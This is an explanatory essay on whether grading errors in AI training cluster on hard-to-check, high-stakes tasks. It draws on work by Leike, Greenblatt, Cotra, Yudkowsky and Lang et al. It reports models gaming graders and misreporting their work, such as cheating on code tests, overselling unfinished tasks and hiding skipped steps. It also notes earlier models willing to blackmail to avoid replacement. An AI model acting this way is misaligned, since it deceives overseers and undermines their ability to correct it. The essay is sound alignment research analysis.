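# Whether grading errors fall on minor details or on the hardest and most consequential tasks

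## What grading errors are, and what it means for them to cluster

A grading error is a wrong judgment of an AI system's work. Developers use grades to measure how good a system is and to train the next one. The grader can be a person, an AI model, an answer key or a set of software tests, and all of these make mistakes. On the optimistic view, most mistakes concern small things, such as an odd number format or a clumsy sentence, and do little harm. On the pessimistic view, they cluster on the tasks where good work is hardest to recognise and where a mistake does the most harm. An optimist and a pessimist can agree on how many mistakes a grader makes and still disagree widely about how much harm they do.

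### How a score trains a model

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of an attempt at it. Code-based graders, which might check whether an output matches a string or a program passes a set of tests, are fast and cheap but can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. AI judges handle free-form work better, but the same judge can score the same work differently on different runs. Human graders are slow and expensive.

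Marks given in testing only describe the model, but reinforcement learning uses marks to change it, making high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a set of probabilities over the possible answers to each prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, describes the usual procedure. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's "advantage", determines how much the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

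Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the grader passes two. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of the two passing answers is in fact wrong, it still gets +1.73. The algorithm has no other information about quality, and so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the grader accepts. (If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.)

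Training on human ratings usually has an extra step. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes how developers collect people's preferences between outputs, fit a second model (the reward model) to imitate those preferences, and then train the policy to score well with the reward model. A rater's mistake therefore reaches the policy through the reward model, which may extend it to outputs that no rater saw.

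### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance happens when the grader passes work that is wrong, and a false rejection when it fails work that is right. A program that compares answers character by character would falsely reject a pupil's 0.5 if the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that falsely accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. It would pass a stock count of 12,001 when the true count is 12,000.

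Gupta and Joshi give separate rates for the two kinds of error, which they call false positives and false negatives. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that it fails. The overall error rate is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of wrong and right answers, so it depends on who is answering. If a grader passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, it errs 6.5% of the time when nine in ten answers are wrong and 18.5% of the time when nine in ten are right.

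Some false acceptances result from reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of doing the task. For example, some AI judges approve a response that consists of a single colon, so a policy that learns to give this response during training can score well without solving the task.

A grader's verdict is wrong if it differs from the ground truth, which is the correct verdict. Establishing the ground truth takes a more reliable method than the grader's own, such as a panel of experts instead of one hurried rater, or a long test suite instead of a short one. Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wanted only the answer. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic,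 its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The test marked this as a failure, although Anthropic considers the result better for the customer. That verdict is a false rejection by the customer's standard, but an airline might well consider it correct.

### Which tasks, and which flaws

The claim that mistakes cluster can be about which tasks out of a thousand get the wrong verdict, or about which flaws a reviewer misses in a single report that has twenty. For flaws, the relevant quantity is severity, meaning how much a single flaw matters, from cosmetic to fatal. People often confuse the two claims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

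Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people evaluating machine-written summaries, with no time limit, missed over half of the critical errors. That miss rate doesn't show whether they misjudged summaries of hard passages more often than summaries of easy ones.

Whether a missed flaw leads to a wrong verdict depends on how severe the flaw is. Suppose nineteen of the twenty flaws in the report are typing errors and one is a wrong drug dose. A reviewer who catches all the typing errors but misses the dose has found 95% of the flaws and still passed a dangerous document. A reviewer who catches only the dose reaches the right verdict despite missing every typing error.

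Casper and colleagues also distinguish simple mistakes, caused by haste, boredom or carelessness, from failures on work that is hard to evaluate even with full information and plenty of time. They consider the simple mistakes fixable and the others a fundamental limit of human feedback. This distinction matches the optimistic and pessimistic views only loosely, since a tired rater can be careless on trivial and serious tasks alike.

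### Task difficulty, checking difficulty and stakes

"Hard" can mean hard to solve or hard to check. Task difficulty is how often solvers get a task wrong, and checking difficulty is how often a competent checker with a fixed amount of effort misjudges an answer. Stakes are how much harm a wrong verdict on the task would do. A task can be high on any one of these and low on the other two.

Proving a difficult theorem has high task difficulty because few people could do it. But if the proof is written in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every step, a computer can immediately determine whether it holds. Cunningham (2025) observes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with tools like this, as programmers check AI-written code with unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one). Gupta and Joshi note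 that Lean only certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the problem they meant to pose.

A competent manager needs only an afternoon to write a one-page memo that advises a hospital to merge two departments, and it would read well. The stakes are high, and the checking difficulty is close to the maximum, because the results take years to arrive, they depend on a great deal besides the merger, and nobody can see what would have happened without it. The task difficulty is unknown, even though the memo looks easy, because counting how often managers get such advice right would require a reliable way to check it, and there isn't one.

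Other tasks lie between the proof and the memo. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of BrowseComp, a set of questions that can require searching hundreds of websites to answer, though checking a proposed answer is often much quicker. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking a solution takes far longer than proposing one.

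The words "fixed amount of effort" in the definition matter because more effort makes some tasks checkable but not others. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post arguing that "hard to verify" covers many unlike things, wants to separate tasks that merely take a lot of effort to verify from the rest. A grader might fail to check one of those tasks in an hour but succeed in a month, whereas the hospital memo stays hard to check however long the grader has. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check, and argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks. If that is right, error rates from benchmarks mostly describe how graders perform on easy-to-check tasks.

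The definition refers to a competent checker, but the grader a developer actually uses can err where a competent checker would not. The program that failed 0.5, for example, rejected an answer any teacher would have passed. The definition therefore comes close to implying that graders err most where checking is hard, but does not establish it, so how error varies with difficulty has to be measured. Even a clear result would not settle the dispute, because the damage depends on whether errors are more common when the stakes are higher.

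### The loss formula

Let *e* be the probability of a wrong verdict on a task, and *s* the stakes of that task. The expected loss per task is the average of *e* × *s* over all tasks, and it splits into two parts:

**expected loss = average error rate × average stakes + covariance of error and stakes**

The covariance is the average of (*e* − average *e*) × (*s* − average *s*). It is positive if verdicts are wrong more often on high-stakes tasks, negative if they are wrong less often there, and zero if there is no linear relation between error and stakes. The formula follows from multiplying out the brackets, so it assumes nothing about graders. The covariance is zero or negative on the optimistic view and positive on the pessimistic one.

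Suppose a grader gives 100 wrong verdicts on 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are small, with stakes of 1, and 100 are large, with stakes of 100. The average stakes are 10.9 and the average error rate is 0.1, so the first part of the formula is 1.09 per task, or 1,090 for the whole set. Moving the errors to different tasks changes only the covariance.

| How the errors fall | Errors on small tasks | Errors on large tasks | Covariance (per task) | Total loss |
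|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1,090 |
| Almost all on small tasks | 99 | 1 | −0.891 | 199 |
| More than half on large tasks | 45 | 55 | +4.455 | 5,545 |

The error rate is 10% in every row, but the loss in the last row is about 28 times the loss in the middle one. An average error rate therefore cannot settle the dispute. Ranking graders by error rate can even place a grader with a higher loss ahead of one with a lower loss. A grader with 50 wrong verdicts, 40 on small tasks and 10 on large ones, has a loss of 1,040, which is five times the loss of the grader in the middle row, who has 100 wrong verdicts.

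Each error that moves from a small task to a large one adds 99 to the loss, and the covariance turns positive once more than ten of the hundred errors fall on large tasks. With 80 errors on small tasks and 20 on large ones, most of the grader's mistakes are about small things, but the loss is 2,080, nearly double what it would be if the errors were spread evenly across all tasks. So a count showing that most errors are minor does not establish the optimistic view unless it is compared with how many of the tasks were minor.

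*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent split for any system that sorts cases into two classes, as a pass-or-fail grader does. It keeps a separate average cost for each kind of error, which suits graders because passing a faulty bridge calculation rarely does the same harm as failing a sound one. In the paper's simulations of customer loss and credit default, a score based on error counts and average costs tracked the true cost well in almost every setting. However, the simulations assigned predictions to customers at random, so errors had no tendency to fall on the expensive ones. The results therefore show that counts are good enough when the covariance is near zero, but whether it is near zero is the point in dispute. Even with random errors, the counts became unreliable once about 2% of customers or fewer brought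 in 60% or more of the revenue, because the total then depended on a few cases.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) measures the tilt directly, by dividing the total cost of the cases a classifier gets wrong by the total cost of all cases. If this share is below the ordinary error rate, the misclassified cases have a lower cost than average. (For the three rows of the table, the share would be 10%, 1.8% and 50.9%.) On a large set of online comments that volunteers or paid annotators had voted toxic or harmless, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% and a cost share of 1.8%. The tilt was slight on photographs of wild and cultivated plants, where the figures were 11.7% and 10.4%.

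The result on comments doesn't clearly support the optimistic view, because Kang and Mussmann based the weight of each mistake on the annotators' votes. By their formula, a mistake on a comment with a 10–0 vote counts about seven times as much as a mistake on one with a 6–4 vote. Comments that split the annotators therefore get low weights by construction, and they are also hard to judge. The same figures would fit a pessimist's claim that errors gather where judging is hardest and that some of those cases matter most. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that they assume agreement tracks importance, and they warn that low agreement may mark cases affecting groups with few members among the annotators. Finding the sign of the covariance for a real grader requires a measure of stakes that isn't based on how easily people agree on the verdict, such as money lost or hours of repair.

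## The view that graders mostly miss small things

On the optimistic view, graders are no more likely to be wrong when the stakes are high than when they are low. The view's best-known defenders each argue for only part of it, usually in debates about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They base their arguments on how easy it is to judge work, how developers respond to failures, how far people can still check current models, and how well machine learning works despite bad labels.

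### Judging work is easier than producing it

In 2023 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks that we care about", and he counted alignment research among them. If he is right, and judging work stays easier than producing it as tasks get harder, graders can be accurate on work that few people could do themselves, and their error rate need not rise as the work becomes more consequential. OpenAI had just promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a project that depended on this argument, co-led by Leike, on controlling systems much smarter than people.

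Leike's main example is code review. Checking whether a suspected bug is real takes much less work than finding all the bugs in a program, so an AI assistant that points out possible bugs makes the reviewer's job easier. Because these suggestions are easier to rate than the whole program, developers can train the assistant on human ratings and then use it to help reviewers judge code they couldn't judge alone. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

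The assistant helps more with false rejections than with false acceptances. If it reports a bug, the reviewer can confirm or dismiss the report, so the reviewer rarely rejects sound code. If it reports nothing, the reviewer can't tell without searching the whole program whether the code is clean or the assistant missed something. The reviewer would need separate evidence that the assistant catches nearly all the serious bugs.

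In 2023, Leike also doubted that human ratings would keep working as tasks got harder unless raters had help, which he thought AI might provide. He said people could mostly tell which of two ChatGPT answers was better because the tasks weren't that complex, but that AI systems improve while raters don't. He added that training on ratings teaches a system to avoid the mistakes people would find, when the aim is for it to avoid all mistakes.

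### Large failures attract attention

If a model deletes a customer's database, the customer will complain within the hour, but users may never complain about slightly wooden prose. Developers therefore fix the graders and training tasks behind large failures but not those behind small ones. Even if a grader starts out making as many mistakes on important tasks as on trivial ones, the mistakes that remain after a few rounds of fixes should be mostly minor.

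Recent history gives this view some support. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), written after Leike had moved to Anthropic, lists some well-known failures of earlier models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler". Leike writes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all become better aligned by the end of 2025. The cheating is a clear case of grading error, since the tests passed code that didn't do the task.

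A smaller example comes from the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports that models oversell unfinished work, mostly on tasks that are large or hard to check. At least a month before the post, a supplier of training tasks had told one commenter that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of this behaviour. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after the post, and the commenter found it better at finishing whole tasks. This evidence is one user's impression and one private conversation, but it fits the argument's prediction.

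How many errors developers must fix for the optimist to be right depends on how the errors are initially distributed. The earlier example had 900 small tasks with stakes of 1 and 100 large ones with stakes of 100. If the grader starts with 90 errors on small tasks and 10 on large ones, and developers eliminate eight of the 10, the loss falls from 1,090 to 290 and the covariance between errors and stakes turns negative. But if the grader starts with 45 errors on small tasks and 55 on large ones, developers have to eliminate 50 of the 55 just to bring the covariance down to zero.

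They can only do that if they find out about the failures. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that much "hard to check" work becomes easier to check later. A strategy memo contains predictions, and six months later a developer could see which ones came true and use that evidence to correct its graders. This would work for a sales forecast, but much less well for the memo about merging two hospital departments.

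A third commenter expects companies to fix mainly the problems that customers can point to, though customers might also find a better model's work more pleasant to use without being able to say why. A list of repaired failures includes only those that somebody noticed, so it would look the same whether unnoticed failures were rare or common.

### People can still check what models do

Leike's 2026 essay offers more systematic evidence, from automated audits. In each audit, an AI auditor receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown that the model under test can stop only by harming people. The auditor tries to get that model to misbehave, and a separate AI judge evaluates the transcript. Leike calls the method "very imperfect" but the best available measure of alignment.

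On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the two Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike thinks the most important lesson is that simple corrections work. Many of the earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added some example data, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for its reward model, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero.

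Models might behave well in an audit because they recognise it as a test. Leike's team looked for signs of this inside the models, and for Opus 4.5 it found and removed a dataset that had caused much of this awareness. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. His best guess is that test awareness affects the scores somewhat but explains only a small part of the improvement, though he doesn't vouch for other companies' models.

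These results are only indirect evidence about graders. If wrong grades had been teaching models dangerous habits, the audits should have found at least some of those habits. However, the scenarios mostly involve misconduct that is easy to recognise, such as blackmail. Checking a model's advice on a hospital merger could take an expert a month, so a good audit score is weak evidence that such advice is sound.

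The audits may also make models look better than they are. *nostalgebraist's shortform* points out that Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide that training. If the company kept adjusting the model until it passed most of the tests, as nostalgebraist suspects, then passing them is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a milder criticism of Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The post accepts the assessment's main conclusions, largely because of prior beliefs, but finds some of the evidence weak that the assessment would have caught a misaligned model.

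Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, supports the claim that people can still check what models do, although he is not an optimist about alignment. Hubinger (2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models are "safely in the regime" where people can understand their behaviour by reviewing it directly. Reviewers sometimes need AI help with long transcripts, but he attributes this to how much the model has done, not to any of it being beyond human understanding.

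Hubinger expects this to end once systems are smarter than their overseers. People would then lose their way of obtaining ground truth, because the work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. He also thinks the misaligned behaviour found so far was easy to detect, since the models often wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. Hubinger would call work checkable if people could understand the transcript given enough time, but a grader working under ordinary conditions, with three minutes per answer, can still make serious mistakes about it.

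### What current models do not do

One of the longest replies to Greenblatt came from a researcher at an AI company who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned". He is probably Sam Marks, because another commenter calls him Sam and Greenblatt's post thanks Marks for comments. Marks leads a team at Anthropic, according to MATS's profile *Samuel Marks*.

The reply accepts that models try only superficially at tasks that are hard to evaluate, and that they misrepresent how much they have done. But it lists several worse things that, a few years ago, seemed plausible for models this capable and that the researcher thinks haven't happened:

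- Models don't work out how their training operates and act to collect high scores from it.
- They don't pursue harmful goals, such as gaining power, persistently and in many settings.
- They don't strategically subvert their training, audits or other oversight.
- They don't strategically cover up their mistakes, and they generally admit to them when someone asks.
- They generally don't try to influence the world beyond the task in front of them.

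He concludes that the bad behaviour comes from learned rules of thumb rather than strategy. That makes it easier to detect, and he thinks it is unlikely to do much harm beyond making the models less useful for some work.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this but drew a smaller conclusion from it. Looking back, he tentatively said he had seen only about a 2% chance that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would be scheming, so the absence of scheming didn't surprise him. He also thought that some OpenAI models, perhaps older ones, had reasoned about their graders fairly competently. Another commenter pointed out that early versions of Mythos Preview had occasionally concealed their mistakes. The researcher called this "a terrifying thing to read in a system card" (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), but doubted that the final version still did it.

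In the dispute about graders, the reply bears on how much harm errors do, not where they fall. If wrong grades on hard-to-check tasks have made models sloppy but not strategically deceptive, each of those errors does less harm than a pessimist might fear. Yet the researcher agrees that models do worst where their work is hard to evaluate. He doesn't think current models are aligned enough to automate alignment research, and he is "quite worried" that developers will fail to make AI good at such tasks in time. He also says Greenblatt's post persuaded him that the problem is more common than he had believed.

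### Leike's reservations

Leike has similar doubts about what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no reliable method of evaluation. His team spent a good part of 2025 on them and made little progress. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques didn't help much.

He also expects that current methods will no longer work in the same way once people don't understand what models are doing on many tasks. Developers would then be "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Simple corrections have worked on models whose outputs people could read, which gives little reason to expect the same success when people can't.

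Leike remains optimistic because he thinks developers can avoid facing this problem directly. They need only a model that matches people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, and human specialists could still read its work. Taste, such as deciding which questions are worth pursuing, is the hardest part of research to evaluate, and Leike says it takes up a very small fraction of his team's time. But choosing the wrong question in an afternoon can waste a year of correctly executed experiments.

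A commenter on Leike's essay doubts that anyone could separate taste from the rest of the work. A model writing research code makes dozens of small judgments about what to plot and which patterns to report, and nobody can double-check them all. Leike suggests letting models try many ideas and then replicate the most interesting results many times. The commenter replies that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake.

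### Training on noisy labels

The importance of a well-known machine learning result also depends on whether repetition removes mistakes. In 2017 Rolnick and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, and found that a network could perform well even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one. The experiment predates today's language models, but optimists have used it to argue that faulty human ratings should make an AI system slightly worse rather than dangerous.

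For example, suppose an image of a 7 has one correct label and twenty noisy ones spread evenly across the ten digits. Two of the noisy labels will be right by luck, so 7 has three labels and every other digit has two. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the network still learns 7 because it is the most common label. But suppose the labellers tend to mistake sevens for ones, and five of the noisy labels are 1. The network will then learn to call the image a 1, and more labels from the same people won't correct it.

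Noise averages out, then, only if the right label is the most common one for each kind of input. A pass-or-fail grader has two labels, so it must be right more than half the time on every kind of task. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee this. A grader that errs on 10% of tasks overall might err on 80% of a group that makes up 5% of the total and on 6.3% of the rest. If it misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, right answers in that group pass 20% of the time and wrong ones 80%, so reinforcement learning will make the wrong answers more likely.

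The argument from noise shows that scattered errors do limited damage. That is true on either view, so the argument can't rule out errors on important tasks.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that the digit experiment didn't have, because the policy's own output determines which answers are graded. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, but always passes one particular kind of wrong answer. That kind scores better than correct work, so training will favour it once the policy produces it, however rare it was at the start. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that learned from human ratings to hover between a ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. More raters probably wouldn't have helped, since they would all have seen the hand from the same angle.

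## The view that graders fail most where work is hardest to check and worth most

The raters saw a robot hand from an angle that made hovering in front of a ball look just like holding it. Pessimists think developers are in the same position on much of the work that matters most. They argue that training favours apparent success over real success wherever graders can't tell them apart. They also believe this problem affects many of the most valuable tasks, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

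### Why training favours the look of success

Training can favor one way of behaving over another only if the two get different marks. If a grader can't tell a thorough analysis from a superficial one, it passes both, and training doesn't tend to replace the superficial kind with the thorough kind. Superficial work even tends to earn a higher average mark, because looking successful usually takes less work than being successful and goes wrong less often.

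Suppose a policy makes ten attempts at a research project that includes one difficult experiment. It runs the experiment in five attempts, of which three pass and two fail because the grader detects an error. In the other five, it skips the experiment and writes a confident summary, and the grader passes them all. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average mark is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.5 and each fail gets −2. The average advantage is −0.5 for the attempts that ran the experiment and +0.5 for those that skipped it, so training will make skipping more likely.

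To reverse this, the grader only has to catch more than two in five of the skipped experiments, because honest attempts failed two times in five. On a harder project, where honest attempts visibly fail four times in five, it would have to catch more than four in five. So the harder a task is to do, the larger the share of skipped work the grader has to catch.

### Systematic errors and rare disasters

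Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings as accurately as possible will learn their errors along with their preferences. If it then maximises the predicted rating, it will favour the cases that raters overrate. More ratings don't help, just as more labels for handwritten digits don't help when the labellers keep mistaking sevens for ones.

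*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about this passage, opens with a reasonable objection. One participant accepts that biased ratings will make the reward model wrong in some places, and that people will lose something there, but asks why being "a little off, in a predictable direction" would be catastrophic. The other replies that ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests ratings that are nearly right everywhere, which would be fine. Even ordinary ratings can be noticeably inaccurate. For example, a visitor might spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues make up only about 30% of the memory, so a rating from memory mostly reflects the rides.

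The participants also consider having people rate a fixed set of descriptions instead of the policy's own output, so that nothing would select for answers that fool the raters. But a reward model fitted to those ratings would have its own errors, and the policy would learn to exploit them. The sceptical participant points out that ratings also reward plenty of genuinely good behaviour, which should make the most extreme outcomes less likely.

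Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect the worst grading errors on the most valuable work. People would want a very capable AI for plans they couldn't make themselves, and they couldn't work out all the consequences of such a plan by inspecting it. He concludes that if an AI's output is powerful enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, humans can't check it before using it. This would be too strong as a general rule about valuable work, since people can often verify a solution they could never have found, such as a long proof in Lean. His conclusion is more plausible for plans that work through markets, governments or human minds, because their results are uncertain even when the plans are fully described.

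In the same year, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) made the argument more concrete by describing a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human ratings of many kinds of task. Alex comes to understand its raters well. When they are wrong and Alex knows better, it gets a higher score by agreeing with them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have scored better by lying about any discovery that the earth goes round the sun.

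Cotra adds that people underestimate certain kinds of harm, including rare disasters. Alex might improve the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain while making it less able to survive rare but very costly shortages. Suppose holding less stock saves $1 million a year but brings a 5% annual chance of a shortage that costs $40 million. The change loses $1 million a year on average, yet a rater who judges it by one year's results will see only the saving 19 times out of 20. Errors can therefore gather where the stakes are high, because the most expensive outcome is the least likely to occur during the period being graded.

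Hiring more thoughtful raters would help, but Cotra expects that Alex would then exploit different mistakes. Honesty can score as well as manipulation only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that deceiving the raters would raise its score, and even then honesty scores no higher. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a related worry, that developers who keep hardening their measurements may get systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. If so, a long run of good results is weaker evidence for the optimist's view than it looks.

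Cotra's story depends on assumptions that she chose for clarity and didn't necessarily believe, such as a company that races ahead with only basic precautions. She expected those precautions to remove most everyday problems, like a model deleting a codebase. She worried about what a model with a habit of flattering raters would do once people had less control over it, but she didn't think that flattering raters in the lab was an existential threat in itself.

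*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes another scenario, in which AIs write up new algorithms and support them with faked data. People use some of the algorithms for a while before unexpected behaviour leads them to investigate. A reader objected that hard-coded limits on a model's output would prevent most failures of this kind. Such limits might work for a list of forbidden commands, but a rule against faked data requires a way to recognise it, and developers who had one could use it as the grader.

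### What Greenblatt saw

Greenblatt's April 2026 post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes a similar but milder problem in models already in use, based mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially when it wasn't immediately clear whether those parts were complete. They then listed at length what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and played down or left out what they had skipped.

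In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one job while waiting for another, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

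This pattern of silence followed by a frank answer came up repeatedly. In one case, a model built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a nicely formatted sample without mentioning the problem. When he asked if there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw. A grader that asked the right question could easily have caught at least some of these failures.

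He also used separate AI reviewers, which were fairly accurate on simple work. On harder work, the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded them that it had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even after he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs with cheating and exaggeration achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' opinion of a project could be surprisingly unrelated to its real progress. Where these problems were worst, a mix of prompts and extra checks he had designed for them fixed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another.

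Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for leaving out parts of a task where they might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission, as happened with the skipped experiment. He suspects the models had learned a jumble of habits that make work appear successful, helped by something like motivated reasoning, and doesn't think they were pursuing a coherent plan to deceive him.

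Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room in its context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once), so it may have learned to do this to avoid being cut off. Opus 4.6, which has a window five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often. But Greenblatt saw much more blatant cheating from Opus 4.6, though he had also started giving it tasks on which cheating was more likely. In many of his examples, he couldn't tell how much of the problem was a lack of the right motivation and how much was a lack of ability.

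All this is one person's experience, and he says his use of the models was unusual. He often left groups of agents working by themselves for long periods on very difficult projects, and he expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and a shortcut was close to something the model was supposed to do. On some groups of tasks like this, he saw cheating well over half the time. Because these conditions occurred together, it is impossible to tell from his report how much of the trouble came from tasks being hard to check rather than hard to do.

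A reader reported similar behaviour in AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on open-ended tasks in public. Agents there "solved" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed, and used the chess program Stockfish in a tournament between agents. This suggests the behaviour isn't limited to one user. But anybody could check whether the hacking tasks had been solved, so these cases don't support the claim that work is worse when it is hard to check.

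Greenblatt's forecasts are more optimistic than his title suggests. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. These figures apply to tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about equally hard to check. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking an answer might be little easier than producing it.

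An optimist who says developers are fixing the failures people notice could accept the 70% figure, and so could a pessimist who says the failures people don't notice will remain. They would disagree about the forecast for very hard-to-check tasks, which is also harder to score because somebody would have to find out whether the work on those tasks was any good.

### A rater who sees only the log

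Greenblatt once asked a model to set up new computers with an existing script. The script failed with error messages, but the model told him that the job was done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already analysed a very similar case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, an AI installs software, and the human rater sees only a log of the output from its commands. They assume that the rater prefers whichever log suggests the better outcome, given what the rater believes about the events behind it.

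In their example, the AI has installed some drivers and can try to install a second program, which may fail. Stopping after the drivers has a value of 0, and a failure that appears in the log has a value of −5. The AI can also run the installation with a setting that suppresses error messages. A failure hidden this way has a value of −(5 + *r*), where *r* is the extra harm done because nobody knows to fix it. It produces the same log as stopping after the drivers. Raters who see that log suspect a hidden failure with probability *p*, so on average they value the log at −*p*(5 + *r*).

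Suppose *r* is 5 and the raters' suspicion, *p*, is 20%. They value the silent log at −0.2 × 10 = −2 and the visible error at −5. Hiding the failure therefore scores higher, although its true value is −10 and the true value of admitting it is −5. In general, hiding scores higher whenever *p* is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here.

More suspicion creates a different problem. At 60%, raters value the silent log at −6, so the AI does better to show its errors. But if the installation is so likely to fail that the AI ought to stop after the drivers, stopping honestly also leaves a silent log and scores −6. Even an attempt that is certain to fail visibly would score −5, so training favours making a bad attempt to show that nothing is hidden.

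Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and training produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show at least one of the two. A policy's average rating minus its average true value equals the amount by which raters overestimate it minus the amount by which they underestimate it. This difference must be larger for a policy that is truly worse than the best one but rated at least as highly, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

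A variation shows how large the loss can be. An installation succeeds 80% of the time, and a success is worth 5 and a failure −1, so trying it is worth 3.8 on average. The default log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The AI can instead produce a detailed log that proves success, but raters find the clutter annoying, which lowers the value of a success by 1. If raters think a silent log means success more than 60% of the time, training favours doing nothing, which is worth 0. If they are less trusting, it favours installing with the detailed log, which is worth 3. Training does not favour the best option, installing with the default log, at any level of trust.

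The model is an argument about incentives, and the paper includes no test of it on a trained AI. The model also assumes that raters' beliefs don't adjust to what the policy does. Raters who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly about it, would rate it correctly on average. Training that takes account of what raters can see would also help in some cases, including the one with the detailed log. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons would leave the true values uncertain.

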